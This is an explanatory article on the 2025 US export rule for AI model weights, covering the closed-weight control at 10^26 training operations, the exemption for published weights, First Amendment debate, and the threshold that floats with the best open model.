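# Open AI weights in the 2025 US export rule: the exemption for published models and the threshold tied to the best of them

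## What did the 2025 rule control?

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the US Commerce Department placed the most advanced AI models under export control for the first time. Its Bureau of Industry and Security set out the controls in the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), better known as the diffusion rule. Most of the rule concerns the advanced chips that developers need to build large models, and a shorter part concerns the models themselves. The model controls can apply to models that a developer keeps private, but they exempt any model that anyone can download, however powerful, and any private model less capable than the best downloadable one.

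The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and removed most of the rule from the regulations in November 2026.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces export controls on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Its rules, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), are based mainly on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. BIS amended the EAR by issuing the diffusion rule as an "interim final rule", which takes effect before the agency asks for public comment.

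### Weights, training and operations

An AI model is a computer program that performs a long series of mathematical steps on its input. Its designers choose the steps and their arrangement, called the architecture, but the model produces gibberish until it is trained. During training, developers run enormous quantities of data through the model while an algorithm checks the outputs and gradually adjusts the numbers inside the model to improve them. Those numbers, called weights, determine how much the result of one step counts in the next, and the model is useless without them.

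BIS controlled the weights rather than the code because architectures and supporting code are often public or can be reverse engineered, while producing a leading model's weights takes thousands of advanced chips several months or more. Once training ends, the weights are a file, and anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run the model, alter it or pass it on.

Some developers let the public download that file. Their models are called open-weight, even if the training data and code remain private. The EAR's term for such material is "published", which means available to the public without restrictions on further dissemination. Other developers keep the file private and sell access to the model, which is then called closed-weight. Their customers never obtain the weights. They usually use the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests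 to the developer's servers and receive the model's answers.

BIS distinguished the most advanced models from the rest by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them, which it called "a reasonable proxy" for a model's performance. It cited research showing that, for a given architecture, more computation goes with better results, and acknowledged that better measures might appear later. It set the threshold at 10^26 operations.

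The rule includes a worked example of how to count training operations. In a model with a single layer of *N* weights, running one piece of data forward takes a multiplication and an addition for each weight, or 2*N* operations. The backward pass, which calculates how to adjust each weight, takes another 4*N*. Training therefore takes 6*N* operations for each piece of data, or 6*ND* for *D* pieces. By the same formula, a language model with a trillion weights, all active at every step, would reach 10^26 operations after training on about 17 trillion tokens, the word fragments that such models process.

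Developers had to include later training, such as fine-tuning, in the total number of operations, but not the work of collecting and cleaning the data. If more than ten percent of a model's operations went into training on unpublished data generated by a single other model, the developer had to add the operations used to generate that data. If the other model was closed, the developer also had to add the operations used to train it.

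### Why copying a file abroad is an export

An export licence is government permission to send a particular item to a particular recipient. American exporters don't need one for most goods. For items on the Commerce Control List, the EAR's catalogue of sensitive goods, software and technology, whether an exporter needs one depends on the item, the destination and sometimes the recipient. BIS can grant a licence, with or without conditions, or refuse it.

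Sending a file abroad over a cable is an export, just as shipping a crate is. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* covers any "actual shipment or transmission out of the United States", in any manner. It also covers releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, which lawyers call a deemed export. Under *Items Subject to the EAR*, a section of the same regulations, items of US origin remain subject to the rules wherever they are, and someone who forwards them from one foreign country to another, which the EAR calls a reexport, may need a licence.

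BIS has long regarded both sending code abroad and offering it for download there as exports, as the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). But it has historically held that no export occurs when foreign customers run software on a company's US server, provided they cannot download it and receive no code, licence key or controlled technology. API access to a closed model fits that description as long as the servers are in the United States. A developer that wants servers abroad, nearer to its foreign customers, has to copy the weights to those servers, and the copying is an export. BIS acknowledged in the diffusion rule that American developers might need to store models abroad for this reason.

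### The control on closed weights

The rule added entry 4E091 to the Commerce Control List. The entry covered the weights of any AI model trained with 10^26 operations or more, and it required a licence to send them to any country.

BIS would review applications under a presumption of denial if the recipient or its ultimate parent company had its headquarters outside a list of nineteen places. These were the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway, Sweden, Finland, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. In one passage of the explanatory preamble, BIS applied the presumption of denial to every application involving such weights, but in another it promised a presumption of approval for the listed places. The binding text limits the presumption of denial to recipients from outside the list.

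Companies based in the listed places would seldom have had to apply for a licence, because an exception named Artificial Intelligence Authorization let them receive controlled weights almost anywhere in the world. The facility that stored the weights had to meet set security guidelines and could not be in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. An American developer could thus have copied its best model to its own secured data centre in Brazil, but it would have needed a licence to give the same file to a Brazilian company, and BIS would have presumed that it should refuse one. The rule depended more on who held the weights than on which country they were stored in. BIS also waived the licence requirement for deemed exports to regular employees of companies from the listed places, so a laboratory in California could let its foreign engineers work on its models as before.

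The control extended to the weights of closed models above the threshold that foreign developers trained outside the United States, if they used advanced computing equipment already covered by the EAR. BIS argued that nobody could train at that scale without advanced chips, and that many foreign developers were using chips made with US technology. It also warned cloud companies that if they trained a model above the threshold for the US subsidiary of a company from a country not on the list, they should ask whether the customer planned to export the weights. BIS also said the provider could be complicit in a violation if the weights left the United States without a licence.

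BIS left three groups of models out of 4E091:

- It did not control the weights of any published model, because it judged that the benefits of open release outweighed the risks for the time being.
- It did not control a closed model trained with fewer operations than a developer would need to match the best published model, even if that number was above 10^26.
- It did not control a model that someone had derived from a published one with only a limited amount of further training.

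The rule placed no new limits on access through an API or through applications such as chatbots. BIS presented this as part of the design. By controlling where the weights were stored, the rule would let people across the world keep using even the most advanced models, while only a few would have the weights needed to run a model without the developer's supervision.

### The risks that BIS cited

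BIS began its case for the control with a February 2024 assessment by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. According to BIS, that office found that AI models could enable advanced military and intelligence applications, support powerful cyberattacks, assist in abuses such as mass surveillance, and make it easier for non-experts to develop weapons of mass destruction. BIS gave the most detail on the last risk, explaining that a model trained on data about chemical compounds or biological sequences could provide protocols and help with troubleshooting. People without expert training might then design and produce a chemical or biological weapon at low cost. The Department of Homeland Security reached a similar conclusion about both states and non-state groups in an April 2024 report.

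BIS gave specific reasons for controlling the weights themselves and not just the use of a model. Developers of leading models usually build in safeguards that stop an application from helping with dangerous tasks, but someone who holds the weights can remove them more easily. Theft would also be nearly irreversible, because a terrorist group that obtained the weights could keep the model's full capabilities permanently. Ordinary computers can store and send the file, so one leak could spread it across the world. BIS therefore considered diversion a greater danger for weights than for chips, which have to be physically shipped.

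The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) expected the serious danger to come from future models. Models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations had already shown "concerning capabilities", BIS wrote, but developers stored them all over the world and foreign sources offered them too, so controlling them would have achieved nothing. Models at 10^26 operations were "the next generation", and government experts agreed that these would significantly lower the barriers to activities that threaten national security. BIS added that it knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It made no such statement about closed models, though its wording implies that it saw few if any above that threshold. In its press release for the rule, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025), BIS described 10^26 as the level at which the controls would "initially"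 apply.

BIS's argument relied heavily on this forecast, which it supported with the agreement of its experts and not with any test of what a model trained with 10^26 operations could do. BIS also cited evidence on the link between computation and performance. That evidence concerns how capable larger models will be in general, and does not show that the danger rises sharply at 10^26 operations.

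### From announcement to repeal

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the rule on 13 January 2025, the day it took effect, and the Federal Register published it two days later. Exporters did not have to comply until 15 May 2025, and the security guidelines for storing weights would have become binding only on 15 January 2026. Companies that could move quickly were free to use the licence exceptions from the start, according to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025).

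By May a new administration was in office, and the rule had drawn protests from industry and from US partners and allies. On 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance date, the Commerce Department said it intended to rescind the rule, would not enforce it and would issue a replacement. In *US Export Controls on “AI Diffusion” Officially Paused* (2025), the law firm WilmerHale told clients it would watch whether the administration brought back the control on closed weights or planned any new restriction on open ones.

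Entry 4E091 stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months but was not enforced. The Bureau of Industry and Security formally rescinded the diffusion rule in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on publication on 19 November 2026. The bureau stated there that the diffusion rule "has never been enforced". A client alert published the same day by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), lists 4E091, the control on weights, among the provisions removed. The parts of the diffusion rule that the firm lists as surviving concern chips: a licence exception for companies that manufacture them, and the worldwide reach of the controls on advanced chips made abroad with US technology.

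## Why were published weights left out?

BIS exempted published weights even though publication spreads them as widely and permanently as the leaks it feared. It explained that it generally leaves published material alone, and that it judged that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks for the time being. People in the wider debate also argue that nobody can recall a file once the public has it, and that a ban on publishing weights might violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

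None of this forced BIS to exempt published weights. It could have required a licence before publication, as the government once did for encryption software, but it would probably have had to defend that requirement in court and might have lost.

### The legal test for "published"

The test is in *§ 734.7 Published* of the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. Unclassified technology or software falls outside the EAR once someone has "made [it] available to the public without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Examples include subscriptions that anyone can buy, libraries open to the public, unlimited distribution at a conference and posting on a public website. An author can also send an unpublished manuscript or dataset to journal editors, or to researchers doing fundamental research, if the author intends it to become public on acceptance.

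The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) classified weights as technology, indicated by the E in 4E091. Published technology is generally outside the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), so published weights would have been outside them even if the new entry had not mentioned them. A note to the entry excludes them anyway and refers to the test for publication in section 734.7. In the preamble, BIS called this treatment "consistent with its general practice". To control published weights, BIS would have had to write an exception to the general rule.

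The test is harder to apply to models that come with a licence. Meta's Llama models are among the best-known open-weight models, and their licence lets people copy, alter and share the weights. But users must follow Meta's acceptable use policy, which forbids uses such as weapons development, and anyone who shares the weights must include the licence. A company that had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released the model needs separate permission from Meta.

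On a literal reading, Llama's requirement to attach its licence terms to every copy restricts further dissemination, and its 700-million-user clause excludes a few members of the public. If that reading were right, Llama weights would not be "published", and Meta would have needed an export licence to post any Llama model above the threshold.

The examples in section 734.7 suggest a looser reading of "restrictions". Newspapers and library books count as published even though copyright forbids most copying of them, so the word can't mean every legal limit on what a reader may do with a copy. Moreover, a ban on using a model to build weapons doesn't limit the model's circulation.

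Under section 742.15(b) of the EAR, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) treats encryption source code as publicly available even if its owner charges a fee for using it in commercial products. That suggests BIS sees no conflict between commercial terms and publication. But BIS thought it necessary to say so for encryption, and section 734.7 has no matching sentence for other software. When the government first eased controls on open-source encryption code in 2000, it distinguished code with such a fee agreement from code without one.

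Weights released under a licence like Llama's would probably have counted as published. In the preamble, BIS defined a closed-weight model as one whose weights "are not published", so it treated open and published as the same thing. It also relied on a report that lists Meta first among the companies releasing models with widely available weights. But BIS did not mention licences in its discussion of open models, so a developer about to release a very large model would have had good reason to ask it for a ruling first. Weights shared only with vetted researchers would more clearly have counted as unpublished, because the public could not get them.

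### NTIA's report and BIS's own weighing

BIS relied on *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which, like BIS, is part of the Commerce Department. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required the department to consult the public about models with widely available weights and recommend a policy. NTIA asked for comments in February 2024, received 332 and held two public events before publishing the report in July.

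NTIA looked at general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of weights that could pose a serious risk to security or public health, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons. It considered the effects of open release on public safety, geopolitics, society, and competition and research. In each area it tried to measure marginal risk, meaning the risk that open weights add beyond that of closed models and other existing technologies. By this measure, publishing a model adds little risk if people can already get the same dangerous help from a closed chatbot or a search engine.

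NTIA found that open weights bring organisations with fewer resources into AI research and weaken a few large developers' hold on the market. They also let hospitals and banks run a model on their own machines without sending private data to anyone. But users can fine-tune an open model to remove its safeguards and distribute the altered version, and the developer can't see what they do with it. NTIA noted that users of closed models can sometimes get round safeguards too, but that open models have significantly fewer safeguards.

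NTIA found the evidence insufficient to show either that restrictions on open weights were warranted or that they never would be. It advised the government to gather evidence, track how long open models take to catch up with closed ones, and be ready to act if the risks grew, including by restricting access to models. It also conceded that the evidence needed to justify a restriction might appear only after someone had built or released a dangerous model. This is a serious weakness in a policy of waiting for evidence, because a release cannot be undone.

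BIS went further than NTIA and determined that "for now" the economic and social benefits of letting developers publish weights without a licence "currently outweigh the risks posed by those models". It argued in part that the best open models were less powerful than the best closed ones. Developers of the open models had used less computation, and developers of closed models had private algorithmic advances that let them build more powerful models with the same amount.

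BIS also compared who benefits from open and closed models. Open weights help small research groups that work on safety or on defences against cyberattacks, and small companies with expertise that the large developers lack. BIS cited translation software, where small firms had built many of the leading applications on open-weight models. Governments and independent researchers can examine open models for risks and develop remedies. BIS wrote that only the developer, those who negotiate with it and thieves can use a closed model's capabilities.

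The benefits in this account are concrete, but BIS did not quantify them or the risks, and it described no specific harm from open models that it had weighed against the benefits. Its judgement also depended on the gap between open and closed models in January 2025, but the exemption had no upper limit and no expiry date. Even a published model trained with 10^27 operations, ten times the threshold, would have been exempt. BIS could have responded only by amending the rule, probably after the release. It promised to keep monitoring the risks, as NTIA had recommended.

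The security guidelines for stored weights, in supplement no. 10 to part 748 of the EAR, follow the same policy and include a clause that protects intentional publication. Without it, a developer that released its own model might have broken its duty to keep the weights from getting out. The White House also said that the rule did not inhibit the publication of open weights.

### Published weights cannot be recalled

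NTIA pointed out that developers who publish weights cannot take them back or moderate how people use them. A hosting site such as Hugging Face can delete its copy, but everyone who has downloaded the file can still share it. The French company Mistral AI released its model Mixtral 8x7B through BitTorrent, where users download pieces of a file from one another, so there is no central server to shut down.

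The problem is less severe for very large models. NTIA observed that large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, whose operators can be subject to takedown requests and other legal measures. Few people could run a model trained with 10^26 operations at home. A control on published weights might therefore have kept law-abiding cloud companies from offering such a model, but it would have done little to stop a hostile government from running one in its own data centre.

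In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) accepts that developers lose control once they publish, but argues that export controls can still work, though "only at the right chokepoints". He opens with a dispute over closed models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all its customers.

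According to *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026), the government lifted the restriction nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards. Cody takes the reversal as a sign that such a restriction is hard to sustain while similar capabilities are available elsewhere. Still, the order took effect at once because the models ran on servers that Anthropic could switch off. If Anthropic had published the weights, every downloaded copy would have kept working despite the order.

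This is a good reason not to control weights that are already public, but a much weaker reason to let developers publish the next model freely. The developer still controls the weights before release, and a licence requirement then is no harder to enforce than the one BIS imposed on closed weights.

Foreign developers were the main obstacle to controlling published weights. BIS expected increasingly powerful models to remain available from foreign sources. It could have claimed authority over weights that foreign developers wanted to publish, as it did over their closed weights. But if a foreign laboratory had ignored the rule and posted its model, BIS could have punished the laboratory without getting the file back.

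### Are weights speech?

Requiring a licence to publish weights would have raised a constitutional question, because US courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, rules that make people get the government's permission before they speak. The requirement would also have come close to a ban on open weights, because a file on a public website is available everywhere, including to the many recipients whose licence applications BIS would have reviewed with a presumption of denial.

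The leading cases come from an earlier dispute about export controls. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, recounts how Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption algorithm called Snuffle in the 1990s. The State Department refused him permission to share the source code or his paper about it. Bernstein sued, and a district court held that both were speech. It even suggested that object code was speech too. Object code is the ones and zeros that source code is converted into so that a machine can run it.

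The federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit also ruled for Bernstein, but more narrowly. It reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. It declined to rule on object code. The government had argued that it was regulating what the code did, not what it expressed. The judges answered that people also write source code for other people to read, and that code doesn't lose protection just because it works. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case before a larger panel, but the government settled before the rehearing. *Bernstein* therefore has no legal force, although other courts often cite it.

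In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), which also concerned export controls on encryption, the Sixth Circuit held that source code is protected because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. Courts can still uphold restrictions on protected code. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit agreed that the source code of a program for unlocking DVDs was speech, but upheld an order against distributing it because the order was aimed at what the program did.

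None of these cases concerned model weights. When NTIA asked for comments in 2024, a group led by the Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla warned that courts might see a First Amendment problem in export controls on publishing weights. The Abundance Institute argued more broadly in its *Public Interest Comment* (2024) that the amendment limits the government's power to restrict both the publication and the use of open models.

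Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, rejects the comparison with source code and compares weights to object code instead. A model's weights are billions of numbers that even a skilled engineer can't read, and people distribute them mainly so computers can run the model. He also argues that being able to learn from a file isn't enough to make it speech. He borrows an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr, that the best way to explain a new padlock is to hand one over, but this doesn't make the padlock speech.

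He allows for exceptions. A restriction on weights might violate the rights of people who want to use the model, just as a ban on selling a video game would violate players' rights even if the game's object code is not speech. It might also violate the rights of someone who publishes weights as a protest against regulation. Even then, he argues, the government could win if it had an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and restricted no more speech than necessary. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* calls the First Amendment objections to SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, "quite weak", including the one about weights, though its contributors disagreed about the bill's merits.

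The padlock argument is persuasive when applied to someone who downloads a model to run a chatbot. It is less persuasive when applied to researchers who study the weights to find out how models work, since no description in prose could replace the file. Much depends on whether a court considers a file's main use or only whether it communicates something.

A case about guns has brought that question to the Supreme Court. In 2018 New Jersey made it a crime to distribute files for 3D-printing firearms to people who are not licensed gun manufacturers, according to *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026), a post in a University of Richmond law journal. Defense Distributed, which publishes such files, challenged the law together with a gun-rights group. In February 2026 a unanimous Third Circuit panel upheld the dismissal of the suit in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, in an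 opinion by Judge Krause (2026). The panel accepted that the First Amendment covers some code, but said that "purely functional code with no actual or intended expressive use does not" qualify, as quoted by Bearing Arms (2026), a gun-rights news site. It found that the plaintiffs had failed to show that their files were expressive.

The Third Circuit refused to rehear the case in April, according to *Third Circuit won’t revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions* (Knapp, 2026). In an August petition, Defense Distributed and Second Amendment Foundation (2026) asked the Supreme Court whether the First Amendment protects "communicative computer code without more, or only upon additional indicia of expressiveness". They say the appeals courts now disagree on this question. Under the Third Circuit's test, a developer that wanted to publish weights would have to point to some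 expressive use, and research might count.

In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, published in October, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech and argues that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections regardless. This is sensible while the question is open, because a licensing system based on the assumption that weights are not speech could collapse if a court decided otherwise. BIS would have had even less legal guidance in January 2025. *Junger* favoured publishers of source code, and the Third Circuit had not yet ruled.

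### Two kinds of file that stayed under control

Section 734.7 contains two exceptions of the kind that BIS would have needed for weights, one of which concerns encryption. An executive order of November 1996 moved encryption software from the list of munitions to the Commerce Department's control list, but the government did not give it the usual exemption for published material. The guidance on publication in the Code of Federal Regulations (2001) still explicitly excluded this software. For several years, programmers who posted encryption code online could not rely on publication to put it outside the rules.

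The government has since relaxed most of this control. Public encryption source code is now outside the EAR, although anyone who publishes code with non-standard cryptography must notify the government. Published object code is also outside the EAR if the matching source code is public on the same terms. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which represented Bernstein, credits his case with changing the export rules.

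The other exception, from January 2020, concerns firearms. A file stays under the EAR, even after someone posts it online, if a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool can use it directly to make a gun or its frame or receiver, the part that houses the firing mechanism. Ordinary published information about guns stays outside the EAR. BIS drew the line at files that a machine can use without further work, and weights are close to that description because a computer can run them at once, though few people can learn anything by reading them.

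BIS could have added a third exception for published weights trained with more than 10^26 operations. This would have been a much broader restriction than the one on gun files, because a general-purpose model has a great many lawful uses and a gun file has essentially one. The encryption controls had also shown that such a restriction could lead to years of litigation. These concerns may have influenced BIS, but it explained its decision as a policy judgement, not a constitutional one. It wrote that it was "not today imposing controls on open-weight models", which suggests it believed it had the power to impose them.

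## How did the threshold follow the best open model?

BIS let developers publish weights of any size, so it chose not to require a licence for a closed model once anyone could download a better one. The threshold started at 10^26 operations and would have moved up whenever a strong enough open model appeared. *The Parting Blow*, a summary for clients by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, says the exclusion lets the scale "float upwards".

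### The formula

In Note 2 to entry 4E091, BIS tied the threshold to the most advanced published model. The note excludes any model trained with fewer operations than a developer would need to match that model's capability using the most efficient published methods. BIS measured capability by "an aggregate of widely used benchmarks", which are standard sets of test questions or tasks.

Write *R* for the number of operations needed under Note 2, and *C* for the number used to train a particular closed model. The floating threshold *T* is then

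*T* = max(10^26, *R*)

and the closed model's weights need a licence if *C* ≥ *T*.

*R* can differ from the number of operations that the open model's developer used. The two numbers are equal if the developer used only the best public methods. If the developer wasted computation, *R* is smaller, because someone else could have reached the same result with less. If it used private techniques, *R* is larger. A developer that published its weights but kept its training methods secret could therefore have raised the threshold above the number of operations it used.

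Law firms summarised the note in different ways. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) defines the threshold as the minimum number of operations needed to equal the best open model's performance, which is close to the text. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) compares the operations needed to train each model, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) calls the exempt closed models "less powerful". The simplest version of the formula replaces *R* with the number of operations actually used to train the best open model. It gives the right answer as long as that model's developer used the best public methods.

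Note 2 also does not say whether *R* allows for training on the best open model's output. Apart from downloading that model, the way to match it with the least computation may be to train a new model on its answers. Under BIS's counting rules, the operations that went into a published model do not count towards the total of a model trained on its output. If *R* allowed for that shortcut, it would be very small and the exclusion would free almost nothing. BIS must therefore have meant training without such help.

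### A worked example

Suppose one company has a closed model A that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train, and another has a closed model B that took 5 × 10^26. The best open model took 4 × 10^25, and its developer used the best public methods, so *R* is also 4 × 10^25. That is below 10^26, so the threshold stays at 10^26 and both closed models need a licence.

Then someone publishes a better model that took 3 × 10^26 operations to train, again with the best public methods. The threshold rises to 3 × 10^26, so model A no longer needs a licence under 4E091, but model B still does.

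The last two rows of the table show what happens if the developer of the new open model trained it less efficiently, or with private techniques that others would need extra computation to match.

| Best open model | *R* | Threshold | Model A (2 × 10^26) | Model B (5 × 10^26) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10^25 operations, best public methods | 4 × 10^25 | 10^26 | Licence needed | Licence needed |
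| 3 × 10^26 operations, best public methods | 3 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^26 | Exempt | Licence needed |
| 3 × 10^26 operations, wasteful training | 1.5 × 10^26 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| 3 × 10^26 operations, private techniques | 6 × 10^26 | 6 × 10^26 | Exempt | Exempt |

A closed model whose training compute exactly equals the threshold needs a licence, because the exclusion covers only models trained with "fewer" operations than *R* and the entry starts at "10^26 or more". BIS wrote "more than" 10^26 in parts of the preamble, but the entry is the binding text. Nobody could estimate *R* precisely enough for an exact tie to matter much.

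The way BIS counted *C* could produce odd results, because the total for a model trained partly on a private model's unpublished answers could include the private model's own training operations. Suppose the threshold is 3 × 10^26 operations and a company has an exempt closed model trained with 2.8 × 10^26. The company trains a smaller model with 5 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of them on the larger model's answers, which is over the ten percent limit. The smaller model's total is at least 3.3 × 10^26, so it needs a licence, although the larger and probably stronger model does not. However, if several private models supplied the data, BIS counted only the one with the most training operations, and it counted no operation twice.

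An American company's closed weights that left 4E091 were still subject to the EAR's separate restrictions on embargoed countries and on certain users and uses. Publishing the weights would have taken them out of the EAR altogether. Closed weights made abroad did leave the EAR when they left 4E091, because BIS had extended its authority only to foreign weights that met the description in that entry.

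### Why the line could rise but not fall

The threshold could not drop below 10^26 without an amendment, because that number is in the entry. Above 10^26, new releases could only raise it. A weaker open model would have changed nothing, since only the most advanced one counted. A developer could not have undone a release's effect on the threshold by taking down the download page, because Note 2 refers to a model that "has been" published.

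BIS did not let better training methods lower the threshold. Suppose researchers published a technique that halved the operations needed to reach any given level of performance. Without this rule, *R* for the open model in the example would fall from 3 × 10^26 to 1.5 × 10^26, and model A would need a licence again although nobody had changed either model. By then, model A's owner might have copied the weights to data centres in several countries. BIS wrote that the number of operations needed "should not decrease with algorithmic improvements", in order "to provide certainty".

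That sentence should also cover the case where, a year later, someone publishes a stronger open model, but methods have improved so much that matching it takes only 2 × 10^26 operations. If BIS recalculated *R*, the better model would lower the threshold. The more natural reading is that the threshold stays where it was, so it is always the highest value that max(10^26, *R*) has ever reached. Progress in open models would then have raised the threshold only when it took more computation than any earlier open model had needed, and not when it came from better methods alone.

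The text does not rule out every fall in the threshold. Without any algorithmic improvement, the agencies might have replaced an easy benchmark with a harder one, which could have changed which open model ranked first, or found a mistake in an earlier estimate of *R*. BIS did not explain whether a company that had relied on the old threshold would have kept its exemption.

Note 2 did not distinguish between American and foreign releases. If a Chinese laboratory had published the best open model, that would have raised the threshold for American companies too, as long as the model's licence terms let it count as published. This follows from BIS's reasoning, because a file on a public website is just as easy to download wherever its author lives. But a foreign developer could therefore end the export licence requirement for an American company's closed model without any decision by the US government.

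### Would anyone steal the weaker model?

BIS exempted closed models that an open one had overtaken because it wanted to reduce the rule's burden on their developers and thought that controlling these models would do no good. It was concerned about diversion, which in export control means that goods reach someone the government would not have approved. BIS argued that anyone who wanted to use AI against US security could download the best open model, and would therefore have "no incentive to divert the model weights of less powerful closed models".

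This argument is convincing if the closed model is worse than the open one at everything the thief wants to do. Theft takes effort and risks discovery, while downloading is easy and legal. The thief can remove the safeguards from either model. A licence requirement would then burden the developer without protecting anyone. This applies NTIA's reasoning about marginal risk to closed models.

But Note 2 compares the operations used to train the closed model with the operations that public methods would need to match the open one, which doesn't establish that the closed model is weaker. BIS's evidence for using operations as a proxy for capability applied only to a fixed architecture, and competing models seldom share one. BIS itself credited closed developers with private algorithmic advances, so a closed model trained with 2.9 × 10^26 operations could be clearly better than an open model for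 which *R* is 3 × 10^26. BIS would have exempted that closed model even though it would have been worth stealing.

The guarantee that *R* would not decrease makes this problem worse over time. A developer that trained a closed model two years after the open release could use two more years of discoveries and still stay below the old threshold. The guarantee gave companies certainty, but the exemption could gradually have grown to cover closed models far stronger than anything the public could download.

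The proxy can also underestimate an open model's capability. In 2026, the German broadcaster DW reported that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, matched or beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in some tests with far less computing power, although that comparison may be about running the models as much as training them. According to The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*, a Stanford report found that Chinese developers were prioritising open-weight models that use computation efficiently. If a developer achieved this efficiency with published methods, *R* would stay low. A closed model that was no better but had used more operations would still need a licence, although by BIS's argument nobody would bother to steal it.

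Even a perfect measure of general ability would miss special skills. Suppose a company trains a closed model with 1.5 × 10^26 operations, mostly on chemical and biological data. Someone else then publishes a general chatbot for which *R* is 3 × 10^26. The specialised model becomes exempt, even if the chatbot knows little about designing toxins and would therefore be less useful to someone planning a chemical attack.

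BIS should have seen this problem, because its own example of a dangerous model was of this specialised kind. When it summed up its case for controlling only the frontier, it claimed that controls on "general purpose models behind the frontier" would be ineffective. But Note 2 applied to "any artificial intelligence model", not just general purpose ones. BIS could have made an exception for models specialised in dangerous fields, but that would have helped only above 10^26 operations, because 4E091 did not cover smaller models of any kind.

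### How a company could find the line

At first, most companies would not have needed to know *R*, because only a developer whose model exceeded 10^26 operations had to find out whether an open model had raised the threshold. Perkins Coie estimated that 10^26 operations was roughly double what developers had used for the most advanced models of the time, and WilmerHale understood BIS to believe that no existing model met the criteria for control.

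Exporters usually decide for themselves which entry on the control list, if any, covers their goods, which is called self-classification. An exporter that gets it wrong may have broken the law. Note 2 let a company classify its own model by relying on guidance published by BIS, or on technical opinions from the Energy Department and the US AI Safety Institute, a Commerce Department body that tested advanced models. BIS added "should such opinions have been published", so it did not promise any opinions. A company could instead ask BIS to decide by filing a classification request.

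On a strict reading, these were the only routes, so a company could not rely on an *R* it had calculated itself from the benchmarks. BIS was less strict in the preamble, where it wrote that self-classification "may rely" on the official guidance or opinions. But it also wrote there that the AI Safety Institute and the Energy Department would determine which closed models were less powerful than the best open one. A cautious company would have asked BIS before exporting, as ArentFox Schiff suggested to any client who found self-classification troublesome.

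The agencies would also have had a difficult job, because BIS did not name the benchmarks or explain how to combine them. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI publishes for both open and closed models, shows how many choices that involves. Epoch AI puts every benchmark on a scale from 0 to 1 and adjusts multiple-choice tests so that random guessing scores zero. If it has tested a model in several settings, it takes the highest score. It also corrects for faulty questions. The first version of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, had an error rate of 43 percent in its first three tiers.

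Different choices could put a different open model at the top. Epoch AI gives an uncertainty range with each score, and where two models' ranges overlap, there may be no clear winner. Such an index also only ranks the models, so to find *R*, the agencies would still have had to estimate how many operations public methods need to reach the top score.

They might have had to repeat this work often. On Epoch AI's index, OpenAI's GPT-4 led for about a year after its release in March 2023, but no later model has led for much more than three months. Those figures include closed models, so the lead among open models may change more slowly. Out-of-date guidance would still have been safe to follow, because better methods and new releases could not lower the threshold, and a model that was exempt under an old number would normally have stayed exempt under a new one. Delay would have hurt companies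 whose models an open release had just overtaken, because they would have had to wait for new guidance or make a classification request.

### When the open model's operations are secret

A developer can publish a model's weights without disclosing how many operations it used to train the model. Under the simplest version of the formula, nobody outside the company would then know the threshold. Note 2 partly avoids this problem because *R* depends on the open model's performance, which anyone with the weights can test.

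Someone still has to convert the test results into a number of operations. If another developer has already reached the same scores with published methods and disclosed its count, that count is an upper limit for *R*, since a more efficient public method might exist. If nobody has, *R* has to be estimated from smaller models by projecting how quickly performance improves with computation. The published file also shows how many weights the model has. With that number and a reasonable guess at the amount of training data, the formula 6*ND* gives a rough figure for the operations actually used, although that figure may differ from *R* for the reasons already given.

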